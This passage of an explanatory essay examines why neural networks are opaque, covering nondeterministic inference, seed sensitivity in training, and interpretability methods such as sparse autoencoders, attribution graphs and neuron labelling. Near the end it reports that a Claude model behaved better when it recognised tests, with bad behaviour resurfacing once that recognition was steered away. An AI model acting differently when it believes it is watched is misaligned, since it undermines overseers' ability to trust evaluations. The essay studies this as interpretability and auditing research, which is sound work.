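Søgaard could give a better reply by changing what we measure. He could say that a system is opaque when even its shortest useful description is too long for us. A number that consists of the digits 01 repeated half a million times is a million digits long, but a person can describe it in one line. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021), which calls for an exact definition of what it means to work out a circuit, mentions research that connects understanding with this kind of compression, measured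 by the length of the shortest program that computes something. A processor has 3 billion transistors but a fairly short description, because the same few circuits repeat throughout it, while a deep network may have no short description.

This would fit much of what Søgaard says, since he recommends making networks clearer by approximating them with much smaller models, even though this loses some accuracy. It also explains why design matters so much. Chip designers can be sure that a short description of their chip exists, because they started with one and built the chip to match it. The makers of a network start with examples and a training rule, so they can't be sure that a short description of the network exists.

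The MOS 6502 had a short description, but the methods that Jonas and Kording tried didn't find it. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) concludes from their experiment that the missing piece was a theory of which structures perform which roles. It also compares the chip with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020 that has about 175 billion weights, 50 million times the number of transistors in the chip.

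People can also lose the description of a program they wrote themselves. Creel discusses climate models, which scientists wrote by hand over many years. The scientists join separate models of the oceans, clouds, ice and vegetation, and when the combination doesn't work properly, somebody adds a kludge, a fix that makes it work for no principled reason. After enough kludges, the scientists may no longer be able to say what method the whole program follows, although people wrote every line. Size is part of the problem, since Creel thinks a smaller program of the same kind would be easier to understand. But kludges would be a problem in a small program as well, because the only description of what they are for is that the program failed without them.

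Researchers can sometimes understand a system that nobody designed. *Reverse Engineering and Robotics as Tools for Analyzing Neural Circuits* responds to Jonas and Kording's challenge by examining the part of a fruit fly's brain that tracks which way the fly's head is pointing. The researcher worked out the effective layout of the circuit, then used a computer to find connection strengths that would make it work as a ring attractor, a circuit that can hold a direction as a patch of activity on a ring. The result behaved like the real circuit. This circuit has fewer than a hundred neurons, which supports Søgaard's view that small systems are readable. It also helped that the researcher already had the idea of a ring attractor.

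So both size and design matter, though not in the way Søgaard's test suggests. A large system is opaque if nobody has a description of it in terms of larger parts. A small system doesn't need one because people can follow it piece by piece. Designing a system is the most reliable way to get such a description, but it isn't the only way.

Jonas and Kording say that a better theory would have helped them. For example, if they had known that the chip contained adders, they could have looked for them. They could have learned that from any textbook on chip design, but researchers studying a large language model have no textbook that lists its parts.

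## Does randomness make neural networks opaque?

People often cite the randomness in deep learning as a reason it is opaque. Duede and Davey, for instance, include the partly random way training sets the weights among the causes of this opacity. The claim is easier to test than most, because engineers can switch off nearly all of the randomness and see whether the network becomes any clearer.

### Where chance comes in

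Before training, a program sets the network's initial weights at random and shuffles the training examples. Many engineers also use dropout, which switches off a random selection of neurons at each step so that the network doesn't come to rely on any one of them. The computer makes these choices with a pseudo-random number generator, which calculates a long sequence of numbers from a starting value called the seed. The numbers look random, but the same seed always produces the same sequence.

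By the time people use the network, the weights are fixed and dropout is normally off. A chatbot can still give two different answers to the same question, because the network produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and another program then usually picks one at random, favoring the more probable ones. Engineers can turn off this random choice, called sampling, by setting the "temperature" to zero, so that the program always picks the most probable token.

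They can also keep the sampling and fix the seed. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, compare this to a simulation that uses random numbers but gives the same result each time it runs with the same seed. The output depends only on the weights, the text so far, the way of choosing tokens, the state of the random number generator and the details of the computer's arithmetic. Most users can't control the arithmetic, which makes outputs harder to reproduce than one might expect.

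### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which a large Qwen model received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with the temperature at zero. It gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

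The differences come from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. It will then get different totals for the same three numbers, depending on which two it adds first:

(1,000 + 4) + 4 = 1,000

1,000 + (4 + 4) = 1,010

In the first line, 1,004 rounds down to 1,000 twice. In the second, 1,008 rounds up to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but a network adds up so many numbers that the order can still change the result. A server handles several users' requests in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which the chips add. The answer about Feynman can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server.

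Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often batching changes a model's most probable token. They had a small Qwen model make 32,640 predictions, first with each text on its own and then in batches of 32. The most probable token changed 62 times (0.19 per cent), and only where the scores of the top two tokens were less than 0.05 apart. When they ran the texts on their own a second time, nothing changed. The computer does slightly different sums for different batches but repeats the same sums when the batch is the same, so the changes aren't random.

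Changing a single token can change the rest of a long answer. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a model that gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent in one run, but in another run put "have" ahead by 46.65 per cent to 46.64. They tested four models on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. In the worst case, a model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations. The variation on those problems disappeared when the same model calculated with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones.

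Another remedy, from Thinking Machines Lab, is to rewrite the calculations so that the chips add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 answers about Feynman came out identical. The rewritten calculations are slower, and in a separate speed test the best version took 42 seconds to do work that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, built the same idea into it.

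With these precautions, a trained network is a fixed function that always gives the same output for the same input, like the square root key on a calculator. But nobody understands it any better than before. We can't explain why the model wrote one answer 1,000 times any more than we can explain why it wrote 80 different ones. Engineers can't switch off a camera's photon noise, by contrast, but they have a formula for it, so the noise doesn't make the camera opaque to them.

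### Two weights and two training points

The randomness in training is harder to dismiss, because it affects which weights the network ends up with. A very small example shows how. A perceptron, one of the earliest kinds of neural network, can consist of a single neuron. This one has two weights, w1 and w2, and calls a point (x1, x2) positive if

w1·x1 + w2·x2 > 0

The perceptron's two weights start at 0. Its only training points, (2, 1) and (1, 2), are both positive. Whenever it fails to classify one of them as positive, it adds that point's two numbers to the corresponding weights. Otherwise it leaves the weights unchanged.

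| Order of training | First point | Second point | Final weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), then (1, 2) | sum is 0, so add it | sum is 4, so no change | (2, 1) |
| (1, 2), then (2, 1) | sum is 0, so add it | sum is 4, so no change | (1, 2) |

Both perceptrons classify the two training points correctly. But for the new point (1, −1), the first calculates 2 − 1 = 1 and classifies it as positive, while the second calculates 1 − 2 = −1 and does not.

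Either one is easy to read. The first gives x1 twice the weight of x2, and anyone can see how it will classify a new point. It gives x1 more weight because (2, 1) happened to come first. By the time (1, 2) arrived, the perceptron already classified it correctly, so (1, 2) had no influence on the weights. The training points alone don't explain the unequal weights, because as a set they are symmetric in x1 and x2.

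With only two training points, a person could try both orders and work out which one produced the weights. Ten points can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, and a large network trains on far more than ten.

Søgaard attributes training-opacity to incremental training, which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples. He argues that this is enough to make even a model with just two weights training-opaque. Size alone isn't enough, because even in a naive Bayes classifier with a million numbers, anyone can work out a given number by counting how often a word appears in the training data, and the order of counting doesn't matter.

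He makes an exception for incremental methods that always arrive at the same result, such as ID5R, which revises a decision tree after each example but ends up with the same tree whatever order the examples come in. The perceptron can be changed to behave like this too. If it adds every positive point to its weights, including those it already gets right, it will finish with (3, 3) in either order. It still learns from one point at a time, but now we can explain each weight from the data alone, as the sum 2 + 1 = 3.

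Søgaard also argues that the way a model was trained can't affect its inference-opacity, which he attributes to size. Suppose a perceptron's starting weights are drawn at random and happen to be 2 and 1. It already gets both points right, so its weights never change. It has learned nothing from the data, yet it is as easy to read as the one that was trained. Two enormous networks with identical weights would likewise be equally opaque, even if one was trained and the other got its weights by chance.

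Søgaard's argument depends partly on the training history not being recorded. He says that two-weight networks are training-opaque because the program doesn't store the order of the examples, or deletes it afterwards, and that a network's history is inaccessible only if nobody has recorded it. An engineer who keeps the seed and the data can recover the order. But Søgaard doesn't think a record would be easy to understand. He compares it to a complete record of a person's life, which we would need to explain how they became who they are. By his count, the history of a network with a million weights and a million batches of data contains at least a million million million interactions.

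### Why a complete record may not be enough

Even researchers who have everything, including the program, the settings and the data, don't understand much of what happens during training. Stein and Raidl (2026) call this learning opacity in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*. Their term is broader than Søgaard's because it also covers questions such as why one training run settles down quickly and another never does. Stein and Raidl compare training to complex natural systems, such as the weather or an animal population, and find three similarities.

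**Sensitivity to the start.** Biologists use a simple formula to model how a population changes from one generation to the next. In one version, with x as the size of the population on a scale from 0 to 1, it is

next x = 4·x·(1 − x)

If x starts at 0.51, it is about 0.530 after ten generations. If it starts at 0.52, it is about 0.996. This formula involves no chance, and anyone can repeat the calculation, but the result is hard to guess without doing it.

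Stein and Raidl think that training is sensitive in a similar way, though mainly to the rule for drawing the starting weights. In one experiment they cite, two rules that differed only in how widely they spread the weights produced test errors up to 12 per cent apart. In another, a network learned under one rule but not the other. Researchers can seldom predict such effects, so they often have to guess at a good rule and try it.

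How far a weight moves depends on the error, which depends on all the other weights. In the XOR network, changing almost any other weight would have changed the error, and therefore the correction to the weight from h2 to the output. Once that weight has moved, the error is different for all the others. Stein and Raidl suspect that this feedback is why nobody has found a manageable formula for how the weights of a realistic network develop. Researchers have to run experiments and draw statistical conclusions instead, and some of their results have failed to replicate.

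How a network behaves can depend on the order and small details of its training data. A network that learns to recognise shapes may do better if it sees squares and circles before rectangles and ellipses. In a case that Stein and Raidl cite, researchers altered a single training picture so slightly that a person couldn't see the change. The retrained network then gave a different answer for 16 out of 30 test pictures.

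Stein and Raidl argue that networks learn through these same properties. A network that wasn't sensitive to its data couldn't learn from them, and gradient descent requires feedback. They conclude that some opacity may be irreducible, and that trying to reduce it "might be a pipe dream", except by building readable models from the outset.

The argument is strong for feedback and for the data, but weaker for the starting weights. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained small image-recognition networks whose starting weights ranged from very small to very large. With a basic method that took small steps, accuracy on new pictures fell from 85.0 per cent to 58.6 as the starting weights grew, even though every network got more than 99.5 per cent of its training pictures right. Training for much longer hardly helped. But with a well-tuned standard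 method, which took larger steps and kept shrinking the weights, the difference disappeared and accuracy rose to 94.2 per cent. So engineers can remove at least one kind of sensitivity, the one to the size of the starting weights.

Two networks with the same accuracy can still differ inside. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, copied an image-recognition network at the start of its training, changed the copy very slightly, and trained both on the same data in the same order. Changing one weight was enough to make the two networks' weights diverge. Both networks worked well, but a network made by averaging their weights did much worse, which suggests that they had found different solutions. Reordering one network's neurons to match the other's didn't help. Making the change after only 0.5 per cent of the training had much less effect.

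The two copies used the same random choices, so randomness can't have made them diverge. Training magnifies small differences early on, whatever their source, though the source is usually the random seed.

### What changes with the seed

If this is right, it shouldn't matter much which random choice changes. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a test with language models of 300 million weights, five for each condition. The standard deviation of their final error was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the order of the data varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the variances added, as they do for independent noises in a camera, the last figure would be about 0.0105. Five models are too few for much precision, but either source seems to produce most of the variation by itself. Even rounding may be enough, since *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026)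 cites several studies in which small differences in how computers carried out the training caused about as much variation as a new seed.

These variations in error are tiny, and overall test scores often barely change either. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) gives average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three models with 3 billion weights and different seeds. But *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found that the scores of models with 1.3 billion weights varied a good deal on some tests, even when the models all received the data in the same order.

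Models with similar scores can also give different answers. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes. At each size, accuracy was mostly stable across seeds. The paper compared individual answers using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two models agree no more often than by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was about 0.5. On questions with four equally popular answers, two models would agree a quarter of the time by chance, so a kappa of 0.5 would mean that they agreed on about 62 per cent. If such a model assessed loan applications, whether someone got a loan could depend on the seed.

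The insides differ as well. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small networks to read a string of 0s and 1s and keep track of whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. All 30 were right every time. The researchers looked for the smallest group of neurons that carried this information by replacing a group's activations with those from a different string and checking whether the answer changed to match. The smallest group had two neurons in ten networks, three in 19, and four in one.

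In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine which earlier words it draws on at each point. They trained models of the same design up to 50 times with different random seeds, then looked for the closest match to each head in the other models. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the heads in the first layer of one eight-layer design scored 1.0 on average, while those in the fifth scored about 0.7. Shrinking the weights during training made the heads considerably more alike. Kwok and colleagues, who used a different measure on image networks, found that shrinking the weights made training less stable, so it is not yet clear how far engineers can control these differences.

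### What a fixed seed leaves unexplained

If a company publishes its program, data and random seed, and makes sure that rounding is always done the same way, anyone with enough computers can repeat the training and get exactly the same weights. If we ask why one weight is 0.37, the company can list every step that moved it there.

For the perceptron, a list like this is a good explanation because its one entry lets us tell what would have happened if the other point had come first. For a large network, the list would have a great many entries, each depending on what all the other weights were at the time. Every entry would be correct, but we couldn't use the list to tell how the network would have turned out without a certain book in its training data. We would have to retrain it without the book to find out, just as we have to work through ten generations to find out what a population of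 0.52 leads to.

The list also wouldn't tell us what the weight does. An engineer could avoid chance by taking the starting weights from the decimals of pi and going through the training examples in alphabetical order. The network might not work quite as well, but there is no reason to think it would be easier to understand.

Random seeds can even help researchers. With one network, they can't tell whether something they find inside is there because of the data or the seed. If they train 30 networks with different seeds and find it in all of them, the seed can't be the reason. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more research on training, says that people who find a mechanism in one network seldom check whether it exists under another seed. It describes one study that compared mechanisms across seeds and found that the general mechanism stayed the same while the neurons involved changed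 considerably.

Other comparisons also suggest that the broad outlines of a network depend less on chance than the details do. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found very similar large-scale structure in small language models trained with four different seeds. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) tracked models' predictions during training. The predictions grew more alike at first, then diverged. They slowly converged again in the larger models but not in the smaller ones. This is encouraging for efforts to explain large networks, because an explanation of a general mechanism may apply to every network trained the same way, even if an explanation of a particular neuron applies to only one.

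## How much of a trained network can researchers now explain?

Researchers can now write short descriptions of most of the neurons they examine in some large language models, and for some questions they can trace part of how the model gets from question to answer. In general, they still can't explain why a model gave one answer and not another. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that works on this, tries to reconstruct the computations inside a trained network from its weights and activations.

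### What makes a neuron fire

The simplest method is to run many pictures or texts through the network, record one neuron's activation for each, and look at the examples with the highest activations. If nearly all of them show dogs' snouts, the researcher labels the neuron "dog snout".

In 2023 a team at OpenAI automated this for GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019 with 307,200 neurons. The team gave a newer model, GPT-4, passages with one neuron's activations marked on every token, and GPT-4 wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activations in other passages from the description alone. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 when they rise and fall exactly together and 0 when they are unrelated. About 1.7 per cent of the neurons scored above 0.7. A score of 0.7 means that the description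 accounted for about half of the variation in the neuron's activations, since 0.7 squared is 0.49.

Knowing what makes a neuron fire doesn't always reveal what the neuron does, as Jonas and Kording found with the transistors that followed the brightness of a dot. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in one of Meta's Llama models that makes the model more likely to write "John", both in text about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when this neuron fires did not mention John. Someone who looked only at the passages would see computer security and the Bible, and might reasonably stop looking for a connection.

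### Three concepts in two neurons

Many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. A well-known one in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014, fired for cat faces and the fronts of cars. Another, in a small language model, responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

For several years the leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a combination of neurons. Suppose a network has two neurons to spare and needs to keep track of three things:

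| In the picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 0 |
| boat | 0 | 1 |
| car | 1 | 1 |

The next layer can recover all three:

cat = max(0, neuron 1 − neuron 2)

boat = max(0, neuron 2 − neuron 1)

car = max(0, neuron 1 + neuron 2 − 1)

A researcher who studies neuron 1 by itself will find that it fires for both cats and cars, but won't find what connects them. The arrangement also causes an error when a cat is sitting in a boat, because both neurons are at 1 and the next layer wrongly detects a car. This error matters little if cats are seldom in boats, so superposition suits concepts that rarely occur together.

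*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) examines why some neurons correspond to a single concept and others don't, and reports that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. If superposition is the reason, labelling neurons one at a time is the wrong way to study a network, because the meaningful units are combinations of neurons.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to undo this packing. It takes the activations of one layer and re-expresses them as a much longer list of numbers, called features, nearly all of which are 0 at any one time. Then it rebuilds the original activations from the features. Training minimises

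(original activations − rebuilt activations)² + λ × total activation of the features

where the first part adds up the squared differences for all the neurons, and λ is a number that engineers choose to decide how strongly to discourage the use of features.

In the example with two neurons, a good autoencoder would learn one feature for cats, one for boats and one for cars. When both neurons are at 1, it could rebuild the activations with the cat and boat features, for a total of 2, or with the car feature alone, for a total of 1. The second part of the formula favors the smaller total, so the autoencoder uses the car feature. It too will therefore mistake a cat in a boat for a car. Researchers don't specify the features in advance but label them afterwards, usually by looking at the examples that activate each one most.

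Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried this on a language model with one layer and 512 neurons, and published the results in October 2023 as *Towards Monosemanticity*. A person rated how well they could understand neurons and features on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater had no idea what it was for, while the median feature scored 12. Many researchers then took up the method.

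Some researchers were later disappointed by sparse autoencoders. The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 working on them. The team predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would cope better with unfamiliar data than an ordinary one, but this turned out to be mostly false. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) also reports that the rebuilt activations still differ significantly from the originals and that this error "shows no signs of going away". The error matters because the missing part may be something the model uses.

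In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's leader, Neel Nanda (2025), says that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of. When researchers already know which concept they want to detect, a linear probe does better. A probe is a weighted sum of the activations, with weights that engineers set by training on labelled examples.

Some researchers applied autoencoders to networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They found that the usual scores for comparing autoencoders often can't show whether the features come from anything a network has learned, possibly because the text has a structure that survives being multiplied by random numbers. So a list of tidy features is not enough to show that the network computes with them.

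### Attribution graphs

Features describe what is active at one point in a network. An attribution graph diagrams how those features lead to a particular output. Researchers first build a substitute for parts of the model in which readable features replace neurons. They then give it a prompt and calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and its connection to an "Austin" feature has a strength of 0.3, it contributes 0.6. Finally, they discard the weak links and group similar features, which may leave a few dozen items out of many thousands.

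In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic published graphs of how Claude 3.5 Haiku reached particular answers. One graph, for a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, ran from features for Dallas to features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California in the original model, it answered "Sacramento". Changing one part had the effect that the explanation predicted, as it did in the XOR network, where changing a weight turned "one or the other but not both" into "one or the other, or both".

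But the researchers got a satisfying result for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and each graph covers a single prompt. The graph also describes the replacement, which is an inexact copy of the model. And it doesn't explain why the model uses some earlier words and not others, which is often the interesting part.

Researchers can check a graph with experiments on the original model, but these can mislead because of what the DeepMind team calls self-repair. When researchers switch off one part of a network, later parts may compensate for the loss, which can make an important part look unimportant.

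### Putting activations into words

Some newer tools produce sentences instead of diagrams. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In December 2025, Adam Karvonen and colleagues tested such oracles on models that had received extra training. The oracles could recover facts and bad tendencies that a model had learned from this training, even when the text it was reading didn't mention them. On four tests, the best oracles did at least as well as earlier methods that use a model's internals.

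A natural language autoencoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but its intermediate representation is text. One model describes an activation in words, and another reconstructs the activation from that description. If the reconstruction is close to the original, the description must contain much of the activation's information.

The descriptions can still include false claims. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of the description, and that the describing model may make up the thoughts people are using it to detect. A good score for rebuilding the activation doesn't rule this out, because the second model may learn to ignore an invented sentence and rely on an accurate one.

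Both tools rely on one large network to explain another. Researchers can check the answers in cases where they know the truth, as Karvonen and colleagues did, but this is also black-box testing.

### The V-shaped neuron

On October 15, 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, withdrew his interpretation of the cat-and-car neuron. He had co-written the 2020 paper that made the neuron famous, and had started OpenAI's automated labelling project. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers misread the main evidence for superposition, and that most neurons make sense as they are.

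He had seen the pictures that activate the neuron hundreds of times. When he spent a few seconds asking what they had in common, he saw a V shape. A cat's face and the front of a car seen from an angle are both pointed. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the noses of bullet trains and the corners of pool tables also activate the neuron, but round shapes suppress it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that the neuron does not respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

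This is a better explanation than "cats and cars", which gives no reason to expect the neuron to respond to a pool table. It needs careful testing, though, because a person who looks long enough will find something in common between any two things. Researchers can test it by checking whether it predicts the neuron's response to pictures that nobody used to arrive at it. On October 30 Cammarata revised the essay to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share.

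Cammarata also re-examined a circuit from the same network that had seemed to show superposition. A car detector appeared to store its signal across several dog neurons for later layers to read. He now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published example.

Finally, he retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements that help deep layers learn, keeping the same size and training data. He had found almost no readable neurons in the original network's last layer, but he could easily interpret 99 to 100 per cent of those in the new one. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, so one neuron responded to cars in general where a larger network had separate neurons for different kinds. If superposition made neurons unreadable, one would expect those in the smaller versions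 to mix unrelated things instead.

Cammarata thinks that most neurons that still look mixed grew from one idea, through a process he calls recursive generalization. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another responded to "pr", some scrambled-looking web addresses and some Bengali. thezvi's *I Can See Everything*, a long review of the essay, quotes Cammarata as saying that he thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. Then he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, and found more "pr" words.

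### From 1.7 per cent to 90

Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, about 90 per cent of the "neuron poles" have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He calls the audit preliminary and the essay a working hypothesis. By comparison, the 2023 project found 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable.

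These two percentages don't measure the same thing, partly because they come from different models. Hindustan Times reports a fairer comparison, in which Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL and judged that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons have just one main meaning. With a sample that size, chance alone would seldom move the result by more than about 4 points either way.

The test changed between 2023 and 2026. In 2023 a neuron counted as explained if a description predicted its activations well enough, while in 2026 it counted if it had one main meaning, which somebody has to judge. A neuron that responds only to sarcasm might easily pass the 2026 test but fail the 2023 one, because sarcasm is hard to predict from one sentence. The tools also improved a great deal in those three years, and these figures don't show how much of the rise is due to better tools and how much to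 an easier test. Researchers could find out by applying the 2023 test to the new descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons.

The unit being counted also changed. In many recent models, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata counts these two poles separately. A neuron that detects one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative therefore counts as two clean poles. If each pole independently had a 90 per cent chance of being clean, both poles would be clean in only 81 per cent of neurons.

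Cammarata writes that the share depends on what one counts as "one thing" and on how far one looks into weak activations. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. He says he would rather not have given a single score, but early readers felt lost without one.

Neel Nanda thinks the essay counts too many neurons as having a single meaning. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and said several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Hindustan Times reports a second objection, which would hold even if every label were right. A neuron for pointed objects might mean something quite different when it fires with a neuron for socks, and could even be part of a plan to take over the world.

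The objection is a good one, even though the plan is a joke. In the example with two neurons, "cat" describes neuron 1 well when neuron 2 is off and badly when it is on. The essay responds that researchers have looked for combinations like this and the one famous case did not hold up. That makes such combinations less likely to be common, but a particular model could still have some, and a safety auditor would want to know about them.

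According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton and Cammarata could both be roughly right, because a person can know what every word in a dictionary means without having read any books that use them.

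### Testing the labels

The technical companion to the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), came out on November 10. It studies a newer Qwen model that sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Cammarata is a co-author.

They first tested how many of the neurons matter at any moment by setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' activations to 0 at every step. The model's error in predicting text rose by only 2.9 per cent. The model therefore depends mostly on neurons' strong activations, so a label that fits only those is less of a problem than it might seem.

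AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Another model, given only a description, was 95 per cent accurate at distinguishing random text from passages in which the neuron fired. It could also write new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is impressive because it goes beyond describing examples the researchers had already seen.

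The 95 per cent figure is less impressive for rare events. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. In 1,000 passages, there would be about 50 false alarms for one real case. This might not matter for a few neurons, but an auditor who used labels to search for something rare would spend most of the time checking false alarms.

In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues simulated a neuron from its description. They removed the neuron's activations, which made the model's predictions worse, and then put in activations that a judge had guessed from the description. When the neuron was strongly active, these guesses repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. They also concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

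Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, studied what neurons add to a model's output. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once, which is good evidence against the most tangled version of superposition. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons are generally related to the fact.

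The number of neurons may be a bigger obstacle than their untidiness. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, measured how many neurons 23 open models need at each token to keep the error from rising by more than 2.9 per cent. In four families of models without experts, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, the share falls from 37.9 per cent to 21.5. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed goes up:

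| Family | Weights | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The post also points out that Tigges and colleagues did not touch the one expert that handles every token. With that expert included, their model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons, not 7.8 per cent.

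Even if every neuron in the largest Gemma model had a perfect label, a person reading one label per second would need more than three days to read the labels of the neurons that matter for a single token, and nine years for a 1,000-token answer. In Zerilli's terms, the model would be intelligible, since anyone could look up a piece and learn something, but hardly fathomable.

These figures probably overstate what is needed to explain a particular output. Keeping the model's general performance intact is a stricter requirement than finding out why it wrote "Austin". inneratom-ai credits the research group Transluce with showing in 2025 that small circuits of neurons can account faithfully for what a model does. Perhaps AI agents can also read the labels and summarize them, but their summaries would need checking, like the sentences from an activation oracle.

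### How research teams judge their progress

Progress toward understanding a whole network is hard to measure. For a time, Google DeepMind's team used the error in rebuilding activations from features, but *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* admits that nobody knew how to interpret the number. An error of zero would have been wonderful but was never likely, and when the error fell, the team could not tell from it what they could now do with the features.

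By late 2025 the team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. It now picks tasks with a clear measure of success, such as finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model, and starts with the simplest method that might work. It still considers full reverse-engineering one reasonable bet among several, but thinks it is far out of reach.

Its favourite example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of bad behaviour fell to 0 per cent, apparently because the model had become much better at recognising tests. The researchers took two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real user, and recorded the activations for each. They then subtracted the difference while the model ran:

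new activations = old activations − k × (activations for "test" − activations for "real user")

where k sets the strength of the change. With the model less inclined to think it was being tested, the rate of bad behaviour came out at about 8 per cent. Nanda points out that this took a single pair of prompts, and that the years of work on complete understanding contributed nothing to it. Sparse autoencoders did no better on the same problem.

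The result was useful but explained very little. The researchers learned how the model behaves when it is less likely to treat a situation as a test, but not how it recognises one. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to judging the field by performance on tasks, because the research that survives will be whatever scored well, whether or not anyone understands more as a result. That seems a fair description of the risk. But the DeepMind team is right that people can think they understand a model when they don't, and a failed prediction is a good way to expose the mistake. The team's tasks can include predictions that test understanding in this way.

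Anthropic has since moved in the same direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, dated December 3, Lindsey (2026) writes that the company's interpretability team long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into readable components. Over the past year, it has turned to work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team wants to catch misbehaviour as it happens and investigate the causes afterwards, which is more urgent now that models do more of their thinking without writing it down. The update appeared seven weeks after Cammarata's essay, which had evidently not persuaded the team to return to its old plan.

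Labelled neurons can also be judged by practical results. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that they generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find behaviour hidden in a model by extra training.

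### A labelled neuron and a camera part

Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to Colorado. From that label, a researcher can predict that it will probably fire in a passage about Denver. The researcher can also look up exactly what the neuron does next. Shone and Dunlap explain that a neuron of this kind multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to a running total that later layers use as input.

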